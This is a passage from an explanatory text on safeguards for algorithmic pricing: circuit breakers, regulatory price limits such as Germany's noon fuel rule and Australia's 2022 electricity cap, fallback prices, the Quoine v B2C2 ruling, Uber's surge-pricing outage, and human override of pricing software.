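The seller can instead widen the stop as evidence grows. In a category of 200 products, false alarms would stop one product about every five days. If false alarms are independent, ten would almost never occur on the same day, so ten stops in one day are a good reason to stop the whole category. Several stopped categories are a good reason to stop everything. A ride-hailing firm can do the same with districts and cities. A stop can also be too narrow, as Uber's first suspension of surge pricing around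 London Bridge may have been.

### The restart test

The simplest rule is to restart the software after a fixed time, but it works poorly. If the cause is still present, the breaker stops the software again as soon as it restarts, and customers see the price jump back and forth. A better rule sets a stricter threshold for restarting than for stopping. For example, the breaker might stop the software when the calculated price is 20 per cent from the reference and allow a restart only when it is back within 10 per cent.

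Stable prices during a stop, however, are weak evidence that the problem is gone, because the stop itself may be keeping them stable. If profnath, one of the two Amazon sellers of *The Making of a Fly*, had halted its repricer at $200, its rival bordeebook would have moved to about $254 and stayed there. Both prices would have looked stable until the halt ended, then started climbing again. The software should therefore keep calculating prices during a stop without publishing them. Profnath's rule would have produced a price just under $254, 27 per cent above the halted price, which would have revealed the problem at once.

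The trial restart has to last at least as long as it would take to detect the original fault. The cumulative-sum test needs about four days to detect ten extra customers a day in the shop, so a model with that error would pass a one-afternoon trial. If a trial fails, the wait before the next one should be longer, or the software will keep running trials that fail.

### Kill functions in financial trading

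Securities regulators already require controls of this kind. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, an EU standard for algorithmic trading, investment firms must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. The firm must know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is behind each order, so it can stop one without stopping the rest. Firms must also limit how many times a strategy may run in succession. When a strategy reaches that limit, the system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

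The main US rule, the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2010 market access rule, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to automatically block orders that exceed preset credit, price or size limits or appear to be duplicates. The rule doesn't use the term "kill switch".

Neither rule covers shops, but a price that a shop has already sent to a marketplace, comparison site or electronic shelf label is similar to an unexecuted order. It stays in place when the shop stops calculating new prices, and a correction may take up to an hour to appear on a marketplace such as Amazon. The seller should therefore measure how long a stop takes from the decision to stop until all customers see the new price.

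### Germany's noon rule

Germany limits price rises across an entire market. Since 1 April 2026, petrol stations may raise their prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time. AWP's *Neue Preisregel an deutschen Tankstellen ab morgen* reports fines of up to 100,000 euros for breaches. The government acted after the Iran war drove up fuel prices, and said it wanted smaller price swings and more transparency. Stations once changed their prices four or five times a day, according to auto motor und sport's *Auch Bundesrat stimmt zu*, but by early 2026 they averaged about 18 changes a day.

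Breiderhoff and Dewenter (2026) write in *Ölpreisschock und Kraftstoffpreise* that automated price-setting is now usual in the fuel trade. The rule also binds stations where a person sets the price, and the official price data doesn't record which stations use software or what kind. Any effect of the rule is therefore an effect on the whole market and can't be attributed to algorithms.

The rule reduced the number of price changes. In *High Noon*, Gregor (2026) counted about 20 changes per station on the last day before the rule and between six and seven on the first day under it. According to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*, the government's first evaluation in June also found six or seven, and concluded that fuel had probably not become cheaper.

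### The effect on petrol margins

The most detailed estimate comes from the research institutes ZEW and DICE. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) uses price reports from about 15,000 stations for the two weeks before and the two weeks after the rule took effect. It calculates each station's retail margin as the price without taxes and fees, minus the three-day average wholesale price in the Amsterdam–Rotterdam–Antwerp region. This margin has to cover the station's other costs as well as its profit.

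Because the rule reached every station on the same day, there was no group of unregulated stations to compare with. Jung and colleagues used an interrupted time series instead, which looks for a break at a known date:

margin = station + weekday + β₁ × after + β₂ × day + β₃ × (after × day) + holidays

Here "after" is 0 before 1 April and 1 from then on. The coefficient β₁ measures the jump at that date, β₂ the trend before it and β₃ any change in the trend.

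| | Petrol (E5) | Diesel |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated jump, cents a litre | 5.7 to 6.4 | 2.3 to 3.1 |
| Standard error | 1.1 to 1.3 | 2.4 to 2.5 |
| Approximate 95% interval, all controls | 3.2 to 8.3 | −2.6 to 7.3 |

Petrol margins, which exclude value-added tax, rose by about 6 cents a litre, so drivers would have paid about 7 cents more. The diesel result is unclear because its interval includes both zero and a 6-cent rise, and diesel margins had been swinging widely before April.

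The method assumes that margins would have continued on their earlier path without the rule. This may not hold, because the war was still disrupting the oil market. ZEW's *The 12 O’Clock Fuel Regulation* quotes Schildknecht as saying that petrol prices had been slower than diesel prices to adjust to the war, so part of the rise in petrol margins could be a delayed adjustment. The timing suggests that this doesn't explain the whole rise. Daily petrol margins stayed within about 2 cents of their 31 March level in the two weeks before the rule, then immediately jumped to around 8 cents above it in the first week and were slightly below 6 cents above it later. Easter also fell in that first week, and the daily estimates can't separate its effect from the rule's.

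The study also measures posted prices, not litres sold. If many drivers moved their refuelling to the cheaper morning hours, the average driver paid less of the increase. The noon rule probably raised petrol margins by roughly 6 cents in its first fortnight, but the evidence doesn't show what happened by the autumn.

In the study, margins rose most at small and independent stations, by 6.5 to 7 cents, and by about 0.8 cents less at the large chains. The results for eastern Germany need care because the introduction describes the effect there as weaker or absent, but the estimates put it 0.7 to 0.9 cents above the effect in the west.

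Jung and colleagues conclude that margins fell in the morning, but their hourly estimates are relative to midnight. Their −5 cents at 7 a.m. means that the change in the margin was 5 cents lower than the change at midnight, so the 7 a.m. margin may still have risen. Their figures are therefore compatible with those in *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (Denter, 2026), which shows higher average petrol prices in every hour of the day after the rule, although crude oil was about a cent cheaper.

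### Why a limit on increases can keep prices up

Before the rule took effect, the German motoring club ADAC warned that stations might set prices high as a precaution if they couldn't raise them later. Denter models this with one seller and two periods. Demand in each period is either low or high, and the seller sees which before setting a price. In the second period, the seller may cut the price but not raise it.

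The shop's numbers fit the model. With plenty of stock, its best price in a quiet period is 14. Suppose that in a busy period customers want 260 − 10p, so the best price is 17, and that the next period will be busy with probability γ. In a quiet first period the shop should charge

p = (14 + 17γ) / (1 + γ)

which is 15 if γ is 0.5. The shop gives up 10 of profit now so as not to be stuck at 14 later. If the second period turns out busy, it would like to charge 17 but can charge only 15. The expected average price comes to 14.75 both with and without the rule, because the higher price early on offsets the lower one later. Customers gain overall, since the price is lower when more of them want to buy.

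Denter also finds that the rule raises the average price when the gap between quiet and busy demand is very large and there is a good chance that the next period is busy. The seller then charges the busy price from the start. But the algebra implies that this price is more than anyone would pay in a quiet period, so the seller sells nothing until demand picks up or it cuts the price. For the shop, the most any customer would pay would have to be at least 44 on a busy day, against 20 on a quiet day. German stations sold petrol all afternoon, so this case can't literally explain the 6 cents.

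Competition, which Denter leaves out, may explain this. Gregor suggests that the rule could help stations align their prices without an agreement, since they all raise them at the same moment. He observes that the noon increase on the first day was so large that later competition didn't bring prices back to their usual level. This is consistent with silent coordination, but also with each station being cautious on the first day of an unfamiliar rule.

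A different model points towards lower prices. Siemroth (2026), in *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit*, considers two competing stations whose customers are partly sensitive to price. If the sensitive share in a given hour is λ, the price without any rule is

p = c + τ/λ

where c is the cost per litre and τ measures how much drivers dislike travelling to the other station. Prices are high during the morning commute, when λ is low, and low in the evening. If stations can raise prices only at 11 a.m., one that cuts its price in the evening is stuck with it for the next morning's commuters. In the model it therefore keeps one price all day, and the average falls.

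The possible saving is small. If two equally busy hours have λ of 1 and 0.75, Siemroth's values of 1.50 euros for c and about 0.28 for τ give separate prices that average about 1.828 euros. A single price would be 1.821 euros, less than a cent lower. Siemroth estimated λ from February prices and takes no position on whether such a rule is a good idea. Germany chose noon instead of 11, and its prices peaked between noon and 4 p.m. rather than becoming flat.

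### Contrary evidence from Austria

Austria has had a similar rule since 2009, and since 2011 its stations have been allowed to raise prices only at noon. Some of the research there found lower prices. Becker, Pfeifer and Schweikert (2021) compared Austria with a weighted mix of other countries (a method called synthetic control) and found that prices fell, especially for petrol. This is a better comparison than the German study could make because it includes countries without the rule.

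The results differ on which version of the rule worked. Breiderhoff and Dewenter report that Becker and colleagues found an effect for the 2009 version that faded over time, while a later study found no effect for that version but a fall in prices after the 2011 change. Austria also introduced a price-comparison service within months of the 2011 change, so researchers can hardly separate the effects of the two. The service at first showed prices only for the five cheapest of the ten nearest stations, which gave stations a reason to price low enough to be listed, whereas Germany publishes every price. Jung and colleagues call the Austrian evidence inconclusive, which seems fair. In a laboratory experiment by Haucap and Müller (2012), the Austrian rule tended to raise prices.

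Short studies of either kind can mislead because sellers may adapt later. In Western Australia, petrol stations have had to fix their prices for 24 hours at a time since 2001. Breiderhoff and Dewenter write that prices fell at first because the rule disrupted coordination between sellers, but that the effect disappeared as the sellers adapted.

### The rule's future and the planned price cap

Opposition to Germany's 12 o'clock rule has grown since the summer. About two-thirds of the independent stations in a trade association's survey wanted the rule abolished, according to *Freie Tankstellen fordern Ende der 12-Uhr-Regel* (dpa-AFX, 2026). The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, also asked for its repeal. *Unterschiedliche Auffassungen zur Kartellrechtsnovelle* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026) reports that the government intends to consider the Bundesrat's fuel proposals in the evaluation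 the law already requires. In December, when the rule was still in force, *Forderungen nach Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026) reported that most participants at an economy ministry round table also wanted it abolished.

The government also plans to cap fuel prices. Under a draft law that the cabinet approved on 2 December 2026, a federal office would calculate the maximum price every working day, starting on 5 or 6 January. *Kabinettsbeschluss* (Bukold, 2026) explains the formula, which averages the second, third and fourth highest of eleven regional wholesale prices, then adds a fixed margin (15.3 cents a litre for E5 petrol) and value-added tax. Because the formula leaves out the most expensive region, one refinery breakdown can't raise the ceiling for the whole country. A seller building a reference price from several feeds could use the same method.

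The formula averages wholesale prices over seven days, which makes the ceiling steadier but slower to respond. If wholesale prices rise by 2 cents a day, a seven-day average is 6 cents behind the latest price, or about 40 per cent of the permitted petrol margin. The three-day average in an earlier draft would have been 2 cents behind. A correction clause applies when prices jump by more than 10 per cent.

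Tomaso Duso, who chairs Germany's Monopolies Commission, expects the ceiling mainly to trim the peak after noon. He told Reuters that stations could respond by cutting prices less during the rest of the day (Hansen, 2026, *Bundesregierung beschließt Spritpreisdeckel*). Bukold expects the same. Breiderhoff and Dewenter add that sellers can align their prices around even a ceiling that follows costs, and that Hungary's rigid cap drove some stations out of the market. The economy minister, Katherina Reiche, also worried about closures and warned that nobody benefits from a low price at a closed station.

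### Australia's electricity market in June 2022

That happened in Australia's main electricity market, which covers the eastern and southern states, within three days of a cap taking effect. Generators offer quantities of power at prices they choose. Market-clearing software run by the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) accepts the cheapest offers and sets a price every five minutes. The software does not use machine learning.

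The market has two price limits. In June 2022 the normal ceiling was A$15,100 per megawatt-hour, high enough to reward power stations that run for only a few hours a year. A second cap of A$300 applies automatically in a region when the prices of the past seven days add up to more than a threshold, which was then A$1,359,100. A week has 2,016 five-minute intervals, so this threshold was equivalent to an average price of about A$674.

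1. In the weeks before, coal and gas had become very expensive, many coal-fired units had broken down, and cold weather had increased demand. Prices stayed high for days.
2. On 12 June, Queensland crossed the threshold and the A$300 cap took effect there. New South Wales, Victoria and South Australia followed the next day.
3. For many generators, A$300 was now less than the cost of fuel. A gas plant that burns 10 gigajoules per megawatt-hour and pays A$40 per gigajoule spends A$400. Generators withdrew capacity from the market.
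4. AEMO forecast shortages and ordered generators to run, which it can do in return for compensation. By 14 June it was directing about 5,000 megawatts in this way.
5. On 15 June, AEMO suspended the spot market in all regions because it could no longer run the market and keep the power supply secure. This had never happened before across the whole market. Normal trading returned in stages, on 23 and 24 June.

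The cap made the shortage worse by turning ordinary sales into losses, and the compensation gave generators a reason to wait for an order instead of offering power at A$300. The cap did not cause the original shortage, though, and some generators withdrew power to save scarce coal or water for the evening peak. The trigger worked as designed. The problem was the capped price, which had stayed at A$300 since 2008 while fuel costs changed. The rule-maker doubled it to A$600 from December 2022.

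### Trading halts on stock exchanges

Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too far, to give investors time to think. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam argued in 1994 that a halt could instead make investors rush, because those who fear being unable to sell during the halt will sell before it, and their selling brings the halt closer. Researchers call this the magnet effect.

In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when its main share index fell 5 per cent and closed the market for the day when it fell 7 per cent. The index crossed both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and again on 7 January. Each time, it fell from the first threshold to the second within minutes of trading resuming. The regulator then dropped the system. Shares might have fallen as fast without the rule, so the episode doesn't prove that the thresholds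 sped up the fall. Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay (2003) found that prices on the Taiwan Stock Exchange rose faster as they neared the daily upper limit, with weaker evidence of a similar effect near the lower limit. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no such effect on the Spanish exchange, where reaching a limit leads to a short auction instead of a ban on further moves.

### Limits inside a single firm

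Unlike all these limits, a firm's own are private. Investors can rush to sell before a 5 per cent halt because the exchange publishes the threshold, but customers can't act ahead of a trigger they don't know about, and rivals can't set their prices at a ceiling they can't see. If one shop decides to raise prices only at noon, its rivals can still undercut it at any hour, so the German margin estimate is no guide to what a similar limit would do to one seller's prices.

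Customers can still see the prices themselves. If the shop's price rises by 5 per cent every hour, they learn that they will pay more if they wait, so in a shortage they have a reason to buy early and to buy more than they need. Once staff have confirmed that a large increase is right, raising the price all at once may do less harm than raising it gradually.

The incentive in Denter's model can also arise in pricing software. An optimiser that plans several periods ahead, with a limit on increases but none on cuts, will keep the price up in quiet hours so that it can reach a higher price when demand rises. One that sets each price without accounting for later periods won't. Equal limits on increases and cuts reduce this bias, but they also slow the correction of a price that is too high.

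A price ceiling can drive away supply when a firm depends on others to provide what it sells. The shop will keep selling units it has already paid for even under a tight ceiling, though it may not reorder. A ride-hailing company that caps fares and pays drivers a share of them can lose drivers within the hour, and sellers on a marketplace can remove their listings just as quickly. Unlike AEMO, these companies can change their ceilings the same afternoon. To know when to do so, they have to count the drivers and listings that disappear while the ceiling is holding prices down.

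## What to charge when the model is switched off

A circuit breaker stops bad prices, but customers still need a price while the model is off. The seller has to choose this fallback price in advance, and it must not depend on whatever failed.

| Fallback | Data it still needs | Who bears the loss | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last price set on good data | A dated record of prices that passed every check | The seller, if costs have risen | Costs jump, or the stop lasts a long time |
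| Cost plus a fixed margin | A reliable current cost | Customers, who pay the whole cost increase | The cost feed is wrong, or nobody will pay the price |
| A simple rule | The last good price and one confirmed input | Seller and customers share it | The input is wrong, or the rule no longer suits the market |
| A price for the worst plausible market | Past sales at many different prices | The seller, who earns less if the market is normal | The market changes in a way the seller ruled out |
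| A pause in sales | None | Customers go without, and the seller earns nothing | The goods are essential, or stops are frequent |

### Frozen prices and cost-plus prices

When the model is switched off, the shop should go back to the last price set on good data, which may not be the last price it published. In this case that price is 14, from before the trouble began. Nightly retraining on sold-out days had cut the price to about 11.19 by the fifth day, and freezing it there would have kept the error.

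Now suppose the unit cost rises from 8 to 15. At the frozen price of 14, the shop loses 1 on each of 60 units, or 60 a day. If it adds its usual margin of 6 to the new cost, it charges 21. California's emergency law would allow that price because the cost increase is real, but the shop would sell nothing, since demand reaches zero at 20. Using the usual percentage markup, 75 per cent of cost, would be worse still, giving a price of 26.25.

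The best price is 17.50, at which the shop sells 25 units and earns 62.50. The shop's best price moves by half as much as its unit cost, so adding half of any rise in unit cost to the last good price gives the new best price. The version of this rule below ignores falls in cost, because a sudden fall may be a data error.

| Daily profit | False alarm | Cost rises to 15 | Only 30 units a day | Cost feed wrongly shows 0 |
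|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen price of 14 | 360 | −60 | 180 | 360 |
| Cost plus 6 | 360 | 0 | 180 | −280 |
| 14 plus half of any cost rise | 360 | 62.50 | 180 | 360 |
| Pause in sales | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cost-plus pricing does worst when the cost feed itself is faulty. The shop then charges 6 and sells 140 units at a loss of 2 each. Under the half-rise rule, if the feed shows 15 while the true cost is still 8, the shop charges 17.50 and earns 237.50 instead of 360, so someone should check the new cost against an invoice. None of these prices changes when stock is short, though the shop could then earn 270 by charging 17.

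Pausing sales never loses money in this example, but it is rarely the best choice. It is better than freezing the price only if the shop is more than 86 per cent sure that the alarm is correct and the cost has risen to 15. Pausing makes more sense for goods the shop can't replace or for sales it couldn't afford to honour.

A frozen price should also have an expiry date. It may be good enough for an hour while staff repair a data feed, but a shop that mistakenly leaves it in place for a month after the cost increase loses 1,800.

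### A price for the worst plausible market

A seller who doesn't know how demand has changed can choose the price with the best worst-case result. Suppose the unit cost is 15 and the shop can't tell whether demand follows the straight line or the constant-elasticity curve, since both fit its past sales at 12 and 14. A price of about 32 is best if the curve is right, earning about 217 a day, but it earns nothing if the line is right. A price of 17.50 earns 62.50 a day if the line is right and about 99 if the curve is right. Under the worst-case rule, the shop charges 17.50, which gives up almost 120 a day if the curve is right.

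Distributionally robust pricing extends this comparison to every market within a set distance of the past one. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Offline Contextual Pricing*, apply it to a seller who has to set prices from old records, without new experiments. Each record gives the circumstances of a possible sale, the price, and whether the customer bought. If P₀ is the probability distribution behind those records, the method rates a pricing policy by

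worst-case revenue = min E_P[revenue], over all P with D(P‖P₀) ≤ δ

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities P are from the old ones. It is zero if nothing has changed. The seller chooses δ, the largest change to guard against.

There are infinitely many such markets, but a known mathematical result reduces the problem to a search for a single number, α:

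worst-case revenue = max over α > 0 of (−α ln E₀[exp(−revenue/α)] − αδ)

E₀ is an average over the old market, so the seller can estimate it from the records. The exponential gives the most weight to customers who bought nothing. Few past sales will have been at exactly the price under test, so the method also uses sales at nearby prices. It combines an estimate of how the seller chose its past prices with an estimate of how customers responded. This makes it less sensitive to errors in either estimate, so it is called "doubly robust".

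To apply the idea to the shop, suppose that 200 people visit each day and each buys at price p with probability 1 − p/20, which gives the usual demand of 200 − 10p. The paper maximises revenue, but the table subtracts the normal unit cost of 8 and uses a δ of 0.05.

| Price | Normal sales | Worst-case sales | Normal profit | Worst-case profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 80 | 50 | 320 | 200 |
| 13 | 70 | 41 | 350 | 206 |
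| 14 | 60 | 33 | 360 | 196 |
| 15 | 50 | 25 | 350 | 172 |

The robust price is about 13, below the normal price. The method guards against weak demand because the worst market for a seller with plenty of stock is one with few buyers. That is the wrong protection in a supply shock, when a shop with only 30 units to sell earns 150 at 13 but 180 at the frozen price. If the cost rises to 15 and the shop still charges 13, it loses 140 a day. Recalculating with the new cost raises the robust price to about 16.75, so even this method needs a reliable cost figure.

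Xu and colleagues prove that the policy their method learns approaches the best possible worst-case revenue as the number of records, T, grows. The shortfall shrinks roughly as T^(−1/3), or T^(−2/5) if demand is smoother, compared with T^(−1/4) for an earlier method. Ignoring constants, these rates give about 0.05, 0.03 and 0.10 for 10,000 records.

The guarantee has demanding conditions. The seller must have had some chance of charging every price in the range in all circumstances, which rules out a shop that has only charged 12 or 14. The records must also include whatever affected both the price and demand, such as a holiday. Events from the old market can become more or less common in the new one, but new kinds of event can't occur. In the shop's model nobody pays more than 20, so the guarantee doesn't cover a market with hoarders who would pay 25, however large δ is.

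Choosing δ is also difficult. At a price of 14, a market where every visitor refuses to buy is at a distance of −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. With a δ that large, the guaranteed revenue at 14 is zero. Nobody can tell from earlier records how large the next shock will be. A robust price is therefore a reasonable fallback if demand may have collapsed, but a poor one in a shortage.

### The emergency price in Quoine v B2C2

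A preset emergency price can be dangerous if its designer assumes that nobody will accept it. B2C2, an automated cryptocurrency trading company, had such a price in its software. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) describes how the company came to sell ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. All the programs involved followed fixed rules.

Quoine ran the exchange and also placed most of the open orders to buy and sell on it. Its Quoter Program set those orders using prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the Quoter Program, which lost its external data and stopped placing new orders for ether and bitcoin. The alert for such errors was switched off. Over the next six days, traders used up the existing orders, and few new orders replaced them.

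Two customers, Pulsar and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. On 19 April, with so few orders left, Quoine's system calculated that their collateral no longer covered their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, with no maximum.

B2C2's software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. If there were too few orders, it used a preset "deep price" of 10 bitcoin for each ether it sold. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote most of the software, had first chosen a much higher figure, then 50, then 10. He wanted the software to keep running without data and to protect B2C2 if a trade went through in extreme conditions. He called the price a "circuit breaker", but it didn't stop the software from offering ether for sale.

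Quoine's forced purchases reached those offers, and B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin in 13 trades. At the market rate, the ether was worth roughly 12 bitcoin. The buyers didn't have enough bitcoin to cover the trades. Pulsar, one of the buyers, held about 13.5 bitcoin, but Quoine's system had no check to stop it from spending some 3,000 on Pulsar's behalf. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and took back the bitcoin, and B2C2 sued.

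Either company could have prevented this with a simple control. Quoine could have capped the price of forced purchases, and B2C2 could have stopped quoting when it had no data.

### The ruling on mistakes made by programs

The court ruled by four to one that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was irreversible. A month before the trades, Quoine had posted a risk statement on its website that allowed it to cancel transactions at an "aberrant value", but it hadn't told users that this changed their contract. The majority held that the statement wasn't part of the contract. They added that it wouldn't have applied anyway, because both programs had placed the orders they were meant to place.

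Quoine also argued that the trades were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was wrong about a fundamental term, such as the price, and the other side actually knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

No one at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority chose that of the programmer, Boonen, from the time he wrote the program until the trades. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the deep price, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake. They accepted the trial judge's finding that Boonen thought such trades unlikely and set the price mainly to protect B2C2. They also held that the buyers had been wrong about how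 the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract.

Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had criticised the trial judge's version of this test on the Oxford Law Blogs (2019). They argued that a programmer can't know about a future mistake, and that a firm could escape the law on mistakes simply by trading through software. The majority replied that the programmer need only foresee the kind of mistake, and that the law can still apply to a firm that discovers a problem and lets its program continue. This answers the objection for a firm that sets its price to exploit a mistake, but a firm that never thinks about who might accept its emergency price keeps the money.

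The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and thought a reasonable trader who learned of the trades would obviously have recognised an error. B2C2 had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority discounted the email because it came after the trades, and thought it showed that Boonen had not planned to profit from such a fault. For Mance, it was enough that B2C2 recognised the error at once and could return the bitcoin without harm to itself or others.

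Mance's approach gives the fairer result in this case, since an honest trader would hardly expect to keep 250 times the market price. It would be harder to apply to smaller errors. If the shop's fallback price is 21 instead of 17.50, a customer who pays it can't easily prove that anything went wrong. The majority's rule is more predictable, but a seller who wants to cancel sales made at a faulty price has to reserve that right clearly in the terms and tell customers beforehand.

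The court left the amount of damages to be decided later. B2C2 lost its separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for it. The court did not decide how the test applies to software that can respond differently to the same input. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses this gap. UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a United Nations template for national laws, covers both this kind of software and software that always responds the same way, and has an article on unexpected actions. In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms that firms could use in their contracts.

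### The night Uber's surge pricing failed

B2C2's emergency price was plainly abnormal. An ordinary price can also be badly wrong, even though it looks safer. On 1 January 2015, for example, a technical fault disabled Uber's surge pricing across New York City for 26 minutes from 1.24 a.m. Fares dropped from 2.7 times the standard rate to the standard rate, which became the fallback price by accident.

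*The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, compares uberX rides in an area around Madison Square Garden on two nights. When surge pricing failed on one of them, the share of requests that ended in a ride fell steeply and waiting times rose. The comparison night was 21 March 2015, when surge pricing worked normally after a sold-out concert there.

| | Concert, with surge pricing | New Year's Eve outage |
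|---|---|---|
| Fare multiplier | 1 to 1.8 | 1, down from 2.7 |
| Average wait | 2.6 minutes | Up to about 8 minutes |
| Share of requests completed | Almost unchanged | Fell sharply |
| Available drivers | Up to twice the earlier level | Data lost |

It isn't clear how far the completion rate fell. The paper states that most riders didn't get a ride, and Business Insider read its chart as showing that Uber met fewer than 20 per cent of requests. But the abstract by Hall and colleagues on Uber's website gives 25 per cent as the share of *unfulfilled* requests, which would mean that three-quarters of riders got a car. The paper's text and chart agree, so the 25 per cent may actually be the share of requests that were completed.

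The concert is a weak comparison, because a spring evening differs from New Year's Eve in both demand and drivers' willingness to work. The change during New Year's Eve is better evidence. The fault seems to have occurred at random, so demand probably didn't shift for some other reason at 1.24 a.m. But the completion rate alone doesn't show how many rides were lost to the outage, because it would fall if the lower fare attracted more requests, even if the number of rides stayed the same.

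The study also does not show that drivers went home. Business Insider reported that their number fell, but the same fault had stopped Uber from recording it, and Hall and colleagues say only that supply "likely dwindled". They also caution that drivers may have gone to the concert because they expected plenty of passengers, whatever the fare. *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners* has better evidence of how drivers respond to surge pricing. An outage hid the map of surge prices from some drivers in ten cities, and the paper compares them with drivers who could still see it. Seeing the map explained 10 to 60 per cent of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves. This supports the claim that surge pricing moves drivers around a city, but not that it brings more of them out to work.

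Jonathan Hall, Cory Kendrick and Chris Nosko wrote the study. Hall was Uber's head of economic research and Kendrick was one of its data scientists. Nosko, of the University of Chicago, received internal data from Uber but no payment. Fortune (2015) described the study as an attempt to argue that higher fares are good for passengers overall. These ties are a reason for caution about the study's choice of examples and its broader conclusions, but a steep drop in completed requests is to be expected when fares fall by almost two-thirds on one of the busiest nights of the year.

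Freezing the multiplier at 2.7 would probably have worked better for those 26 minutes, because demand was still high. It would have worked less well if the fault had lasted until morning, when fewer people wanted a ride. Uber could have used data from earlier years to store a fallback multiplier for each hour of a predictable night such as New Year's Eve, but it would have no comparable data for an attack or a siege.

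## Human override

A stored fallback price covers only the situations someone has foreseen. In other situations, a seller needs a person who can step in, as Uber's staff did when they suspended surge pricing by hand. An override is a person's decision to replace or block the system's price. It lets the seller use facts that no data feed contains, but it can also replace a sound price with a worse one or stay in force long after the reason for it has gone.

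### What an override needs

On the morning when the shop's faulty stock feed shows 20 units instead of 60, the manager phones the storeroom, learns the true count and stops the software from raising the price to 18.

The manager can override the model's price without anyone's permission because the shop has put her in charge of prices. If three people shared the job, each might assume that another had acted. She also has information that the software doesn't have. If she merely felt that a price of 18 was too high, she would have no such advantage over a model fitted on thousands of sales. She has time to decide because the software holds large price changes for an hour before publishing them.

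The shop can only know that the override control works by trying it on an ordinary day. The control should hold the price everywhere the shop sells, including on marketplaces that take an hour to update. Improvised repairs are risky. In 2012, staff at the trading firm Knight Capital made a software fault worse when they tried to fix it.

The manager then records her reason for the override, which is that the feed showed 20 in stock when a storeroom count came to 60. Without that note, whoever fits the next model can't tell that the stock figure was false. She also sets when the override will end, such as when the feed matches a physical count, or at six o'clock unless she renews it. If the override lapses, the software should go through the restart test described earlier before it publishes prices again.

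An override's end condition is easy to neglect because a forgotten override triggers no alarm. If the unit cost rises a week later and the price is still fixed at 14, the shop loses as much as it would with a late cost feed, and every screen shows the price as approved by a person.

### How many prices a person can check

A person can approve prices before publication, intervene while the software is running, or review prices afterwards. Only approval can stop a bad price before any customer sees it, but it delays every price and takes the most labour.

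To check a price properly, a reviewer has to consider the product's cost, stock, recent prices and rivals. If that takes three minutes (an assumption that sellers should replace with their own timings), one person can check 20 prices an hour. A reviewer who spends only 30 seconds on each price can check 120 an hour, but will catch little beyond a misplaced decimal point.

The workload varies widely between sellers. Managers at the fashion retailer Zara had hundreds of prices to set each week during clearance sales (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023, *Believing in Analytics*). At the online fashion retailer Zalando, an average product category contains about 39,000 products (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024, *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*). The table compares these figures with the 500,000 daily updates in Rodion Larin's system and the 107 false alarms a day that 100,000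 products could produce.

| Items to check | Number | Hours at 20 an hour | Hours at 120 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Zara manager's prices for a week | 200 | 10 | 1.7 |
| One average Zalando category | 39,000 | 1,950 | 325 |
| One day's updates in Larin's system | 500,000 | 25,000 | 4,167 |
| One day's false alarms | 107 | 5.4 | 0.9 |

The Zara manager could approve every price, but doing the same for Larin's system would take more than 3,000 people working eight-hour days. A large seller can therefore require approval only for exceptions, such as price changes above 20 per cent or products that bring in the most revenue. One person can handle about 160 of these a day.

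Approving prices in batches may not get round this limit. At Zalando, category managers propose discounts to replace the algorithm's, and pricing managers approve or reject them in groups that can contain thousands of products. Huelden and colleagues explain that the pricing managers check only whether the overall level of discount suits the country. That is a reasonable way to control the budget, but it won't find one absurd price among thousands.

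Intervention during operation takes fewer people, since they act only when something looks wrong. But customers see a bad price before anyone can correct it, and someone has to be on duty whenever the system is running. Review afterwards comes too late for those customers, but reviewers can see how the price turned out and can work from a random sample. If 5 per cent of the day's prices are wrong, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one of them. If 1 per cent are wrong, the chance of finding one is 63 per cent. Checking the sample properly takes five hours.

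### When a human limit improves the price

Even a careful check is useful only if the person's judgement adds something. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, analyse when it does, using petrol pricing as their main example. An algorithm recommends a price, and a station manager who knows the neighbourhood sets a cap:

final price = min(algorithm's price, manager's cap)

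Suppose the algorithm recommends $5.10 a gallon. The manager thinks the station can charge at most $5.00, because the station around the corner charges $4.80, so the manager lowers the price to $5.00. If the algorithm recommends $4.90, the manager accepts it.

The first result is that the manager's cap usually brings no benefit once there is enough data, provided that the algorithm gets closer to the best price as its data grows and the cap doesn't improve in the same way. A high recommendation may reflect a rise in demand that the manager has missed.

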